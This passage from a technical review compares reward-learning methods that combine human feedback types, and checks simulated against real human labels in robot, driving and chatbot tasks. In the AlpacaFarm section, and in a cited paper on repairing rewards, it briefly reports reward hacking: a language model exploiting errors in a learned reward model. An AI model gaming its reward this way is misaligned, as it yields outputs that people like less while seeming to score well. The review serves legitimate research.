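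The same noise level affects each feedback type differently. Noise can reverse a comparison, which then teaches the learner the opposite of the truth, but it can't reverse a demonstration, because the learner always ranks demonstrations above random behaviour. The program also adds noise to the recording without replaying the movement, so a noisy demonstration can contain body positions that the robot would never pass through. A clumsy person's demonstration is a real movement with physical consequences, such as an arm hitting a box. Metz and colleagues call their assumption about demonstrations simplistic and warn that their noise for comparisons may underestimate misclicks and misunderstandings.

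In HalfCheetah and Walker2d, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons became much less similar to the true reward as noise increased. Rewards learned from descriptions were less affected, and those learned from demonstrations were less similar even without noise but changed less. The agents often performed well despite the noise, and moderate noise sometimes improved their performance, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that moderate noise keeps the reward model from giving too much weight to nearly identical pairs.

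Human errors may follow a different pattern. Eight participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns, which a simulated teacher would have rated alike.

### Averaging six reward models

Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each feedback type and then combined the models. The simplest version averages the six models' predictions at every step. A second version gives less weight to models with more uncertain predictions. Each reward model consists of four partly overlapping networks, and the spread of their predictions measures the model's uncertainty. If the spread is 0.1 for one feedback type and 0.2 for another, the first gets twice the weight.

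This weighting can detect a model trained on too little data, but it is less suited to detecting systematic errors in the labels, because four networks trained on labels with the same error will tend to agree. A feedback type whose labels are consistently wrong could therefore get a high weight.

In HalfCheetah, the combined reward matched the best single feedback type and did clearly better than the average single type. In Walker2d, it was at or below that average. The ensemble had about six times as much feedback as a model trained on one type, because each of its models had its own dataset of around 10,000 labels. The HalfCheetah result therefore doesn't show that mixing types makes better use of a fixed number of labels. Averaging could protect a designer who doesn't know which type will fail, but it gave little protection in Walker2d.

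Preliminary trials on HalfCheetah, with a simpler setup and five types, suggest that choosing among the types works better than averaging them all. Every pair of types that excluded corrections scored higher than either type alone. Corrections were the weakest type, and including them worsened the results. But Metz and colleagues knew this because they could score every agent on the true reward, which nobody can do when the reward is a person's own preferences.

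### MAVRL: one reward for all the feedback

Baur and colleagues object to combining models afterwards, because separately trained models can differ in scale and in how certain they are. Their method, MAVRL, infers a single reward R from all the feedback at once:

p(R | all feedback) ∝ p(R) · p(comparisons | R) · p(demonstrations | R) · p(ratings | R) · p(stops | R)

The left side is the posterior, the learner's belief about the reward after seeing the feedback, and p(R) is its belief beforehand. Each remaining factor is a likelihood, the probability of that feedback if R were the true reward. DemPref multiplies probabilities in the same way, but it infers a short list of feature weights and uses only two types of feedback.

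Comparisons follow the noisy-choice formula. Each action in a demonstration counts as a noisy choice among the available actions, based on the reward the person could still collect after each one.

For ratings, the model assumes that people perceive a clip's quality with some error and report the band it falls into. The bands can differ in width. A clip rated 4 is probably better than one rated 2, but the learner doesn't assume it is twice as good.

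The model of stops also uses their timing:

chance of a stop now = 1 − exp(−λ · accumulated shortfall)

The shortfall of a step is how much worse the robot's action was than the best one available, and λ sets how strict the person is. At λ = 1, an action with a shortfall of 1 leads to a stop with probability 0.63. In the simulations, only a tenth of the shortfall carries over to the next step, so if the robot then takes the best action, the probability of a stop falls to about 0.1. A stop is therefore mostly a response to the last action or two. This model also learns from the steps where the person didn't stop the robot, unlike the model of stops that Jeon and colleagues proposed.

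Amortized variational inference uses a neural network to approximate the posterior, because calculating it exactly would mean considering every possible reward function. The network outputs an average reward and a variance for each situation. Training adjusts the network until rewards drawn from these outputs make the feedback likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the initial belief. A second network estimates long-run values, which the models of demonstrations and stops require, and a further penalty keeps the two networks consistent.

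Because every feedback type enters as a probability, the designer doesn't have to choose how much each type counts, whereas Mehta and Losey did so by deciding how many pairs to generate. The assumed noise determines those weights instead. On the grid tasks, the learner assumed a β of 5 for comparisons and 10 for demonstrations, the same values that the simulated human used. With people, someone would first have to estimate these values, for example through a calibration like the one Ghosal and colleagues ran.

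### More feedback or a better mixture

Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL on three control tasks and three grids, one with a cliff, one with a reward that is hard to find, and one with traps. They scaled the results so that random behaviour scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100.

They ran two versions of the test. In the first, the amount of each type of feedback was fixed. On the grids this was 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration, so a learner with all four types received 385 items. In the second, every learner on the grids had a total budget of 64 items, however many types it used, and an automatic search determined how to divide them among the types.

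| Feedback | Cliff, fixed amounts | Sparse, fixed amounts | Trap, fixed amounts | Cliff, equal budget | Sparse, equal budget | Trap, equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59.2 | 80.0 | 78.3 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 74.5 |
| Demonstrations | 80.4 | 95.0 | 46.5 | 45.4 | 60.7 | 45.0 |
| Ratings | 41.1 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 61.6 | 64.7 | 59.2 |
| Stops | 84.1 | 90.0 | 46.1 | 16.9 | 15.0 | 41.7 |
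| All four | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 | 61.9 | 52.9 | 46.3 |

With a fixed amount of each feedback type, combining all four beat using any one alone on all three grids. This advantage disappeared when the mixture and the single types had equal budgets. Comparisons alone then did much better than the mixture on Trap, and ratings alone matched it on Cliff. On Sparse, three of the four types scored higher alone than the mixture did, though standard errors of around 10 points make that ranking uncertain.

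The highest score on each grid at an equal budget came from combining two feedback types. Demonstrations with ratings reached 99.1 on Cliff and 88.2 on Sparse, well above any single type, but only 55.5 on Trap. The best pair on Trap was comparisons with ratings, which reached 75.5, barely better than comparisons alone. Mixing types can help a great deal at a fixed budget, but the right mixture depends on the task, and using every available type was not a safe default.

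In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, demonstrations alone beat all four types together even with fixed amounts, by 115.7 to 93.5. (Scores can exceed 100 because agents trained on the true reward don't always find the best behaviour.) The mixture included the same 32 demonstrations, plus 2,304 comparisons, ratings and stops. More feedback can't make a learner worse on average if it has a correct model of the feedback and calculates exactly, so the loss probably comes from the approximation or the training. Baur and colleagues suggest that when rewards are sparse, the extra types can add more noise than useful information. When the search divided a budget of only 256 items among all four types, they scored 112.4, close to demonstrations alone, which again scored 115.7.

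The two versions differ in more than the amount of feedback. On Cliff, demonstrations alone scored 80.4 with a single demonstration and 45.4 when the budget allowed for more. Extra data with few or no errors shouldn't nearly halve the score, so the separate searches for training settings must also have had a large effect. The search could have given a four-type learner almost the same mixture as the best pair, so that learner's poor result may partly reflect how many more ways there were to divide the budget, with at most 200 attempts to find a good one. The budget also counts a whole demonstration and a single rating as one item each, even though they take different amounts of effort.

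Here, too, an accurate reward did not guarantee good behaviour. On Trap, with an equal budget, the learner that used four feedback types came closest to the true reward, by a measure that ignores differences that can't change the best behaviour. Yet its agents scored 46.3, while those of the learner that used only comparisons scored 74.5 with a less accurate reward.

### Corrupting one type at a time

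Baur and colleagues then made one type of feedback at a time unreliable without adjusting the learner's assumptions. For comparisons, they lowered the simulated human's β from 5 to 0.01, which made its answers almost random. For demonstrations, they lowered it from 10 to 0.1. They added large random errors to the ratings, and they made the simulated human far more lenient about stops than the learner assumed. They used the same amount of each type of feedback as in the first test, including only one demonstration.

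The table shows how much of its original score each learner kept on two of the grids.

| Corrupted type | Only that type: Cliff | Only that type: Sparse | All four types: Cliff | All four types: Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 79% | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| Demonstrations | 19% | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| Ratings | 72% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Stops | 35% | 22% | 100% | 90% |
| All of them | n/a | n/a | 43% | 50% |

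When comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted, the other three types made up for nearly all of the damage. They did not make up for a corrupted demonstration, which was about as bad as corrupting all four types. This weakness was milder on Trap, where the four-type learner kept 77% of its score with a corrupted demonstration.

Each figure averages only ten runs. On Sparse, the four-type scores and their standard errors exactly match what we would see if each run either succeeded or failed completely. In that case, the difference between 100% and 90% is one failed run, and 50% means five runs failed.

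Baur and colleagues call demonstrations the "structural weak point" of the mixture, but the setup offers a simpler explanation. Coin flips favour each side about equally often, so 64 random comparisons largely cancel out, even for a learner that trusts them, while a single demonstration has nothing to cancel it. With its β of 10, the learner also assumes that the demonstrator is almost perfect, so it can explain the many bad actions in a nearly random path only by changing the reward. Ghosal and colleagues described this danger of overestimating β. The learner might have done much better with several demonstrations, or with a realistic β for them, but the corruption test included neither.

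The lenient stops come closest in this test to an injected bias, because leniency is a stable habit that doesn't average out. The four-type learner performed well despite it. But a lenient simulated human objects to the same mistakes as a strict one, only less often, and never stops the robot for doing something that scores well under the true reward.

### Errors without disagreement

In both studies, the simulated human bases all its feedback on one reward. The researchers can make its answers less reliable, but no setting makes it demonstrate one goal and choose according to another. When one type of feedback is corrupted, the best response is always to trust the other types, because they still reflect the reward used for scoring.

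When types of feedback really conflict, trusting the majority may be wrong, and multiplying the likelihoods can produce a reward that the person never expressed. Suppose someone's demonstrations keep the mug perfectly level but their comparisons favour speed. A "level" reward gives the demonstrations a probability of 0.9 and the comparisons 0.1, and a "fast" reward does the opposite, so the product for each is 0.09. A compromise reward that gives both a probability of 0.5 is chosen instead, because its product is 0.25.

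The closest thing to a disagreement in Metz and colleagues' data is a mismatch between two groups of feedback types. Ratings, comparisons and descriptions come directly from the true reward, whereas demonstrations and corrections come from experts who don't maximise it perfectly. In Walker2d, the scores of five experts trained in the same way ranged from 3,098 to 5,860, and the researchers kept the best four. Metz and colleagues consider this mismatch the biggest limitation of their method for generating feedback. The mismatch is stable, but it reflects the experts' limited skill, because they were trained to maximise the same reward that produced the ratings.

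MAVRL's formula also assumes conditional independence, which means that once the reward is known, an error in one answer doesn't change the probability of errors in the others. The simulated human meets this assumption by drawing each error separately, but a person's errors can have a common cause, such as a misread instruction. If one misunderstanding leads someone to give a comparison and a rating that each favour a wrong reward by 4 to 1, the learner multiplies the odds and gets 16 to 1, although the person made only one mistake. A third type of feedback from the same confused person would raise the odds further.

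Baur and colleagues acknowledge that they used only synthetic feedback. They write that people's feedback may show "systematic biases, inconsistencies, or context-dependent judgments", and leave tests with people to future work. Metz and colleagues also call for human experiments. Programs produced all of their feedback, but they write in their conclusion that the paper "demonstrates the effectiveness of multi-type human feedback".

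### Other mixtures tested in simulation

In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) also found little support for one best mixture. Their method, LEOPARD, turns all feedback into rankings. Good demonstrations rank above everything the agent does, and demonstrations of failure usually rank below it. A learner given two types of feedback gets half as much of each as it would get of one type alone, which makes the comparison fairer than giving it two full datasets.

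The researchers tested LEOPARD in four environments with synthetic feedback and 16 runs per condition. Good demonstrations alone worked best in Lunar Lander and Ant, demonstrations with comparisons worked best in Half Cheetah, and a mixture of all the feedback types worked best in a cliff-walking grid. The researchers call these results "somewhat mixed and noisy", but note that demonstrations with comparisons did consistently well. In every environment, LEOPARD also beat both rival methods of combining those two types.

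LEOPARD ranks demonstrations above the agent's latest behaviour, which is wrong once the agent becomes better than the demonstrator. The simulated demonstrators had trained on the true reward, so they were less likely to expose this problem than the mediocre Enduro player in the Atari experiments.

In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) give a theoretical argument for starting with demonstrations. Their agent first learns from expert demonstrations and then improves through comparisons. They derive an upper bound on its regret that falls as the number of demonstrations grows. In simulated control tasks, the agent had lower regret than agents that either only copied demonstrations or learned only from comparisons.

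Larian and colleagues found that the environments feedback comes from can matter more than the number of feedback types. They prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. For example, a robot can't learn how far to stay from stoves if all its feedback comes from a kitchen without one. Their algorithm therefore chooses a few informative environments first, then the feedback to give in them. They tested it on two kinds of grid, with 50 layouts each, and held back 10 of the layouts to see whether the learned reward carried over to them.

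When the algorithm chose the environments, a single feedback type was enough to bring regret on new layouts to zero in one kind of grid and almost to zero in the other, which contained lava. Mixtures of demonstrations with a second type also came close to zero, but they had little room to improve on a single type. Regret was higher when the feedback came from randomly chosen places. In the lava grids, the learner then gained more from stops than from comparisons, because the teacher stopped the agent just before it entered the lava, while two random routes rarely differed in how much lava they touched. The DemPref participants' robot had a related problem when it learned in a single scene and then met a box in a new position. Larian and colleagues' algorithm needs a teacher who knows the true reward and every training layout and never makes a mistake, and they leave noisy human feedback to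 future work.

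## The same learner trained on scripted and on human labels

Metz, Baur and their colleagues used only simulated feedback, so nobody knows how their learners would have done with human feedback. The direct way to find out is to train the same learner twice, once on labels from a simulated human and once on labels from people, and keep everything else the same. Several studies have done this, mostly with comparisons alone, so they measure the gap between simulated and real labels, not the value of combining several kinds of feedback. "Scripted labels" here means comparisons answered by a simulated human.

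### Five flaws in one score

In the B-Pref benchmark, Lee and colleagues gave an error-free simulated human one flaw at a time: random choice, mistakes, skipped questions, ties or short-sightedness. The tasks were walking on two or four legs, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. The learner had no information about which flaw was present. Of the two algorithms tested, the newer one, PEBBLE, did better in most environments. It explores on its own before receiving any comparisons, and it rescores all its past experience whenever the reward model changes.

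All five flaws distort the task's built-in score, but none adds anything the score leaves out. If the score doesn't account for a limp, neither does any version of the program. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no single flaw matches real people exactly. They designed B-Pref to work without human input, so it can't show which setting comes closest to people.

### When people look beyond the score

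Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, trained three reward models on both kinds of labels. The simplest scores each step of a clip separately and adds up the scores. Another also takes into account what happened earlier in the clip. Their own model, the Preference Transformer, uses this history and also learns how much each step matters:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(Σ w · r in A) / [exp(Σ w · r in A) + exp(Σ w · r in B)]

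Here r is the reward for a step given everything before it, and w is the step's weight, which depends on the whole clip. A fall can therefore have more weight than a second of ordinary walking. When a four-legged robot crossed a maze, the weights spiked as it turned towards the goal or flipped over.

The agents learned offline, from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The researchers answered the human comparisons themselves. They answered between 100 and 1,000 per dataset, which took at most ten minutes for most datasets. The scripted labels came from a program that made no errors. The table gives average scores over four datasets per group. For the mazes and for walking and hopping, a score of 100 is expert level. For the robot arm, the scores are success rates in percent.

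| Tasks | Labels | Steps scored separately | With history | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Mazes | human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Walking and hopping | human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm | human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The two simpler models did worse with human labels than with scripted ones in every group, while the Preference Transformer's averages hardly changed. For walking and hopping, the model with history scored highest with scripted labels but well below the Preference Transformer with human labels. This reversal is uncertain because some hopping scores had a standard deviation of 30 points or more across runs.

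The Preference Transformer's average score in the mazes was about the same with scripted and human labels, but its scores on the two large-maze datasets changed a lot. With human labels instead of scripted ones, its score rose from 23.1 to 42.4 on one dataset and fell from 44.5 to 19.6 on the other. The fall is well outside the spread between the eight runs, while the spreads with scripted and human labels overlap slightly for the rise. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show how much the scores would have changed with a new set of human answers.

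Kim and colleagues found that the human labels often differed from the scripted ones on all tasks, and they warn that tests with scripted labels can mislead. In one pair of clips, the program chose the one where the robot was closer to the goal, although the robot was lying on its back, while the person chose the other clip.

Some of this disagreement came from the instructions. The human labellers had written instructions to mark down a hopping robot that lands unsteadily, or a walking robot that uses only one leg, even if it travels further. The program followed the task's score, which rewards forward speed and staying up, and penalises energy use. The measured gap therefore includes the difference between these two descriptions of the goal as well as any human error. The researchers also evaluated walking and hopping by the task's score, which favoured the program's version of the goal.

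### Crowdworkers instead of researchers

Kim and colleagues chose labellers who knew robotics well. *Uni-RLHF* made the same kind of comparison with about 100 crowdworkers who had no research experience in robotics or reinforcement learning. Its labelling platform supports five feedback types, but the paper reports human data for only three.

| Feedback type | What the person does | Human data |
|---|---|---|
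| Comparison | picks the better of two clips | 29 tasks |
| Attribute | compares two clips on several qualities, such as speed and stride | a walking robot |
| Keypoint | marks the decisive moments in a clip | two mazes |
| Rating | sorts a clip into a class, such as good, average or bad | none reported |
| Visual | marks the important objects in an image | none reported |

Only the comparisons were also labelled by a script. Using keypoints as intermediate goals raised an agent's score from 59.5 to 131.7 in one maze and from 97.1 to 150.6 in the other, but there were no simulated keypoints to compare this with. The researchers collected each type of feedback on different tasks and left combining the types to future work.

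For every task, the crowdworkers saw five examples with a detailed explanation, and the researchers discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on questions experts had already answered. In a driving task, this raised agreement with the experts to 98%. Unfiltered labels would probably have led to worse results.

The researchers trained agents with three offline algorithms, called IQL, CQL and TD3BC. They combined each with a simple reward model that scores steps separately and with their own version of the Preference Transformer. These are the average scores on nine datasets of walking, hopping and running:

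| Algorithm | Simple model, scripted | Simple model, crowd | Transformer, scripted | Transformer, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |

The label source made almost no difference to the averages with IQL. With TD3BC, however, the simple reward model was 11.5 points ahead on scripted labels and 19.9 points behind on crowd labels. Each condition had only three runs, and in some conditions the results varied widely between runs.

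IQL scores on individual datasets also moved in opposite directions, although the averages were stable. With the transformer, crowd labels raised the score on one hopping dataset from 37.5 to 67.8 and lowered it on another from 64.4 to 22.7.

In three simulated driving scenarios, the learner had an average success rate of 71% when trained on crowd labels and 63% when trained on scripted ones. Most of the difference came from a left turn at a junction, where the rates were 70% and 52%. An agent trained directly on the task's reward succeeded only 53% of the time there.

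Human labels can beat the reward they are supposed to approximate, probably because the researchers measured success and told the crowd to prefer a car that reaches the finish over one that doesn't. The task's reward has eight parts, including distance travelled, lane changes and time, so a high total doesn't necessarily mean the car finished. The crowd's instructions were therefore closer to the measure of success than the program's reward was. In the walking and hopping tests, the scripted labels had the corresponding advantage because the program and the evaluation used the same score.

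### Ten labels per task

The most recent of these comparisons, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), starts from only 10 labelled pairs of clips and extends their labels to 10,000 or 50,000 unlabelled pairs. Its method, VOTP, uses a model trained on videos of everyday human activities to represent each clip as a list of numbers. It matches unlabelled clips with similar labelled ones and gives each unlabelled pair the preference of the labelled pairs it resembles most.

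Luu and colleagues reused Kim and colleagues' human labels for walking and hopping. For four robot-arm tasks, they collected new labels from four people with no background in robotics. The last column below comes from a separate test in which they set every reward to zero, so the agent could learn only from the recorded behaviour.

| Task | Scripted labels | Human labels | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
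| Hopping, half expert data | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
| Walking, data from a partly trained agent | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Walking, half expert data | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

The rows for sliding and sweeping may contain copying errors. In the original table, both scripted entries are 57.6 ± 5.4, where the second number is the spread over five runs. The paper's main results also give 57.6 for both tasks, but with a spread of 7.4 for sweeping, so sweeping's 5.4 is probably a copying error. The two human entries also share a spread, 11.3, which could be another copying error. The paper's text mentions six datasets, but the table has seven. The two averages are correct for the seven rows, and nothing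 suggests that the scores are wrong.

The drop of 3.1 points comes entirely from the two walking datasets. On the other five, the average was 75.2 with scripted labels and 75.6 with human ones. On the walking dataset with expert data, the agent scored 90.8 with human labels and 100.7 with no reward at all. The human labels may have made the agent worse, though with five runs each the difference could be chance. Half of that data shows an expert walking, so an agent can do well just by imitating it, even if the labels don't help.

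The agent in the zero-reward column, which had no reward information, averaged 54.2. Scripted labels raised that average by 24.4 points and human labels by 21.3, or about 87% as much.

The table leaves out one hopping dataset on which human labels worked better. Luu and colleagues had already used human labels for it in their main results, because scripted labels didn't work with any of the methods they compared, even in large numbers. But on the same dataset, Kim and colleagues had found the opposite with their simplest reward model, which scored 62.8 with scripted labels and 11.6 with human ones. Evidently, which labels work better can depend on the learner.

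### Simulated annotators for language models

A robot task has a built-in score that a program can consult, but a chatbot's answers have no such score. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore simulated human annotators by prompting language models such as GPT-4 to choose the better of two answers. Because they had no true reward for comparison, they checked these choices against people's.

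A pool of 13 simulated annotators, which varied in model and prompt, agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time. Another crowdworker agreed with it 66% of the time, so by this measure the pool was about as good as a person. A single GPT-4 prompt did better, at 68%.

The researchers nevertheless flipped 25% of the pool's answers at random before training on them, which should lower its agreement with people from 65% to about 58% (0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25). They did this because people are inconsistent. A single human label differed from the majority of three in 35% of cases, compared with 10% for a single GPT-4 prompt, 26% for the pool and 43% for the pool with flips.

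The flips mattered for reproducing over-optimisation. With human labels, training harder against the learned reward first produced answers that people liked better, then answers they liked less, as the language model exploited errors in the reward model. The pool with flips reproduced this rise and fall, but the single GPT-4 prompt produced no decline. It also wrongly made generating 1,024 answers and keeping the one with the highest learned reward look much better than reinforcement learning. Further tests suggest that flips alone are enough to produce the decline, though it was strongest with both the flips and the pool.

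The main test by Dubois and colleagues was whether training methods rank in the same order in simulation as they do with people. They trained a model with each method on simulated comparisons and had simulated annotators judge its answers, then repeated this with human comparisons and human judges. Each method's score is the percentage of answers that the judges preferred to those of a fixed OpenAI model.

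| Training method | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Training on the best of many answers | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| 52,000 example answers, no comparisons | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| 10,000 example answers, no comparisons | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Training on the preferred answer of each pair | 36.6 | 37.9 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the two models trained without comparisons, so their rank correlation is 0.94, where 1 means identical order. The paper's headline figure of 0.98 also includes models the researchers had not trained, such as GPT-4. For those models, only the judges changed, not the training labels.

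The two models trained without comparisons also have the same training in both columns. That leaves four methods to test whether the source of the training labels changes the ranking. They kept their order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Two other methods did poorly in simulation, and the researchers didn't test them with people. If either needed real labels to work well, this comparison would not have shown it.

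The simulator that best imitated human inconsistency was a poor source of training data. When people judged the results, a model trained by reinforcement learning on the pool with flips won 43% of the time, slightly less than the 44% it won before this training. The win rate was 50% after training on the single GPT-4 prompt and 55% after training on human labels. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend the pool with flips for choosing between methods and a consistent annotator for training a model that people will use. These figures come from 2023 models, and newer annotators may match people more or less closely.

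Agreement with people also has limits as a goal. Both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred longer answers. A simulated annotator that shares a person's bias agrees with that person more often without judging the answers any better.

### Three different standards

Similar average scores, agreement on labels and agreement on rankings answer different questions, and a simulation can pass one test and fail another.

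Average scores show whether a particular system would do about as well with real labels, but they can match even when the ranking of methods changes. For example, if two methods score 80 and 78 with scripted labels but 77 and 79 with human labels, each method's average changes little, but the second method now scores higher. An average can also stay about the same while scores on individual tasks change a great deal, as the maze results show.

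Label agreement ignores the direction of differences, so it can't distinguish random noise from a systematic difference, such as the contractors' preference for easy hits in the Atari game Breakout. Labels with high agreement can also lack human inconsistency. The GPT-4 prompt with 68% agreement misrepresented over-optimisation, while the noisy pool with about 58% represented it much more accurately.

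Rankings show which method to choose, but they don't reveal a loss that affects all methods equally. If two methods score 80 and 70 with simulated labels but 50 and 40 with human labels, the ranking is still correct, and a designer who trusts the simulated scores will overestimate both methods by 30 points.

Claims about fusion depend on how the feedback mixtures rank. Testing the claim that demonstrations with comparisons beat comparisons alone, for example, would mean training on each mixture with both simulated and real feedback. AlpacaFarm did this for training methods that all used the same type of feedback. The nearest equivalent for feedback types is the driving study by Abi Nader and colleagues, where adding steering corrections to speech helped with real drivers but not with simulated ones.

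## How people compare and rate behaviour

The simulated humans described so far mostly compare two clips by adding up the true reward in each and picking the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested whether real people compare clips this way.

### Reward so far or quality of decisions

The partial-return model applies the noisy-choice formula to the reward collected within each clip and ignores everything before and after. Knox and colleagues proposed a regret-based model, in which people judge how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. If every action has a certain outcome,

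regret of a clip = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)]

where V is the most reward the agent could still collect from a position onwards. A clip of perfect decisions has a regret of 0. The person tends to pick the clip with less regret:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(regret of A − regret of B)]

This regret belongs to a single clip and is distinct from performance regret.

Suppose a delivery van is six moves from its destination. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward and arriving adds 50, so the best total from here is 44. In clip A the van drives two moves towards the destination. In clip B it drives two moves away and picks up a coin worth 1.

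| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during the clip | −2 | −1 |
| Best total still available afterwards | 46 | 42 |
| Regret | 44 − (−2 + 46) = 0 | 44 − (−1 + 42) = 3 |

Under the partial-return model, a person picks B with probability 0.73, while under the regret-based model they pick A with probability 0.95. Lowering β makes choices noisier and moves the 0.73 towards 0.5, but never below it, so no amount of noise will make a program that adds up rewards pick A more often than B.

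The models also differ in how they account for luck. Someone who follows partial return prefers a clip of a person buying a winning lottery ticket to a clip of a person keeping their money. Under the full regret-based model, which uses expected outcomes, buying the ticket is a bad decision even if it wins.

According to Knox and colleagues, the models will disagree on tasks such as chess and football, where the reward is constant until the end, and on tasks where the aim is to reach a goal quickly. The two ways of judging gave nearly the same labels in the locomotion tasks of Metz and colleagues, so a benchmark built on similar tasks may hide the difference.

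### What 50 people preferred

Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards stated in dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, mostly three moves long. The researchers recruited 143 people online, then excluded 58 for failing a comprehension test and 35 for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 answers. Because of these exclusions, the results describe people who understood the assigned reward and paid attention.

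The researchers measured how well each model predicted these answers by cross-entropy loss, where lower is better and predicting 50% every time scores 0.693. The partial-return model scored 0.620 and the regret-based model 0.573. These scores correspond to giving the observed answers a typical probability of 54% and 56%, so the regret-based model was better but still left most of the variation unexplained.

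A more flexible model, with a separate weight for each part of the regret formula, scored 0.548. With the weight for reward during the clip set to 1, the end position had a weight of 0.94 and the start position 0.53. In the regret-based model all three weights are 1, and in the partial-return model the two position weights are 0. People therefore cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the reward it earned during the clip. This may also explain why a labeller in Kim and colleagues' study rejected a robot that was closer to its goal but lying on its back.

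Knox and colleagues also added a fixed chance of a random answer to each model. This did not improve any of the predictions, which is further evidence that random noise doesn't account for the difference. A simulated human could instead use the three fitted weights, with a planner or a trained expert to supply V. However, the weights come from one simple game and would need to be measured again for other tasks.

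### The effect on the learned reward

When the researchers learned rewards from about 180 or more human answers, both models led to near-optimal driving. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret-based model did so more often than the other model.

This test included a second batch of answers that Knox and colleagues had collected only to improve the partial-return learner's results. Without that batch, the partial-return learner scored −12.7, while the regret-based learner scored 0.999, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1.

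The low score comes from an ambiguity in adding up rewards. If the learner adds 2 to the reward of every move, the totals of two equally long clips rise by the same amount, so every comparison stays the same. But a move with a reward of −1 now has a reward of +1, and the van gets the highest total by never arriving. Clips that end early remove the ambiguity, and leaving out only the pairs that contained them again gave a score of −12.7. The partial-return learner also did worse without such clips when a program gave the answers, so a simulated human can reveal this particular failure.

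Another ambiguity appears only when the answers contain no errors. Suppose an agent can stay safe for a reward of 0 or gamble, with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a program that compares outcomes by total reward ranks winning above safety and safety above losing, so its error-free answers can't show whether the gamble is worth taking, however many are collected. Errors help distinguish the two cases because people make fewer of them when the difference in reward is large. Knox and colleagues consider it undesirable for an algorithm to rely on these errors having exactly the assumed form.

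*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people compare behaviour by regret but the learner assumes they add up rewards. The learned numbers then measure how good each action is compared with the best one available in that position. A robot can still use them to choose the right action in the environment where people made the comparisons. But they are not the reward, and a robot using them may choose the wrong action in a new layout where a different action is best.

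More recent work avoids the problem in different ways. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates comparisons of whole trajectories instead of short clips, because adding up rewards within clips produces labels that don't match human judgments. Total reward and regret rank complete runs the same way if the runs have the same start and outcomes are deterministic. However, comparing whole trajectories makes it harder for the learner to work out which steps mattered. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between total reward and regret. It assumes that people understand how the agent they are judging affects its surroundings, which requires less knowledge than recognising the best possible decisions.

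### Changing people's answers to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) instead kept the learner's model and tried to change how people answer. They ran five experiments, mostly with the same delivery game and assigned reward. Each experiment had a control group and one group for each model the researchers wanted people to follow.

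The table shows how often people picked the clip that an error-free version of the target model would pick. The last experiment includes a third model, change in expected return, which adds the reward during a clip to the improvement in V from start to end. It gives the same answers as regret when outcomes are certain, but when they are uncertain it also counts good and bad luck.

| What the researchers changed | Target model | People (target group, control) | Match in control group | Match in target group |
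|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's total or regret | partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed each clip's total or regret | regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people in the same game | partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Trained people in the same game | regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, then tested a new game | partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
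| Trained people, then tested a new game | regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reworded the question | regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Reworded the question, uncertain outcomes | change in expected return | 10, 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Reworded the question, uncertain outcomes | regret | 10, 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

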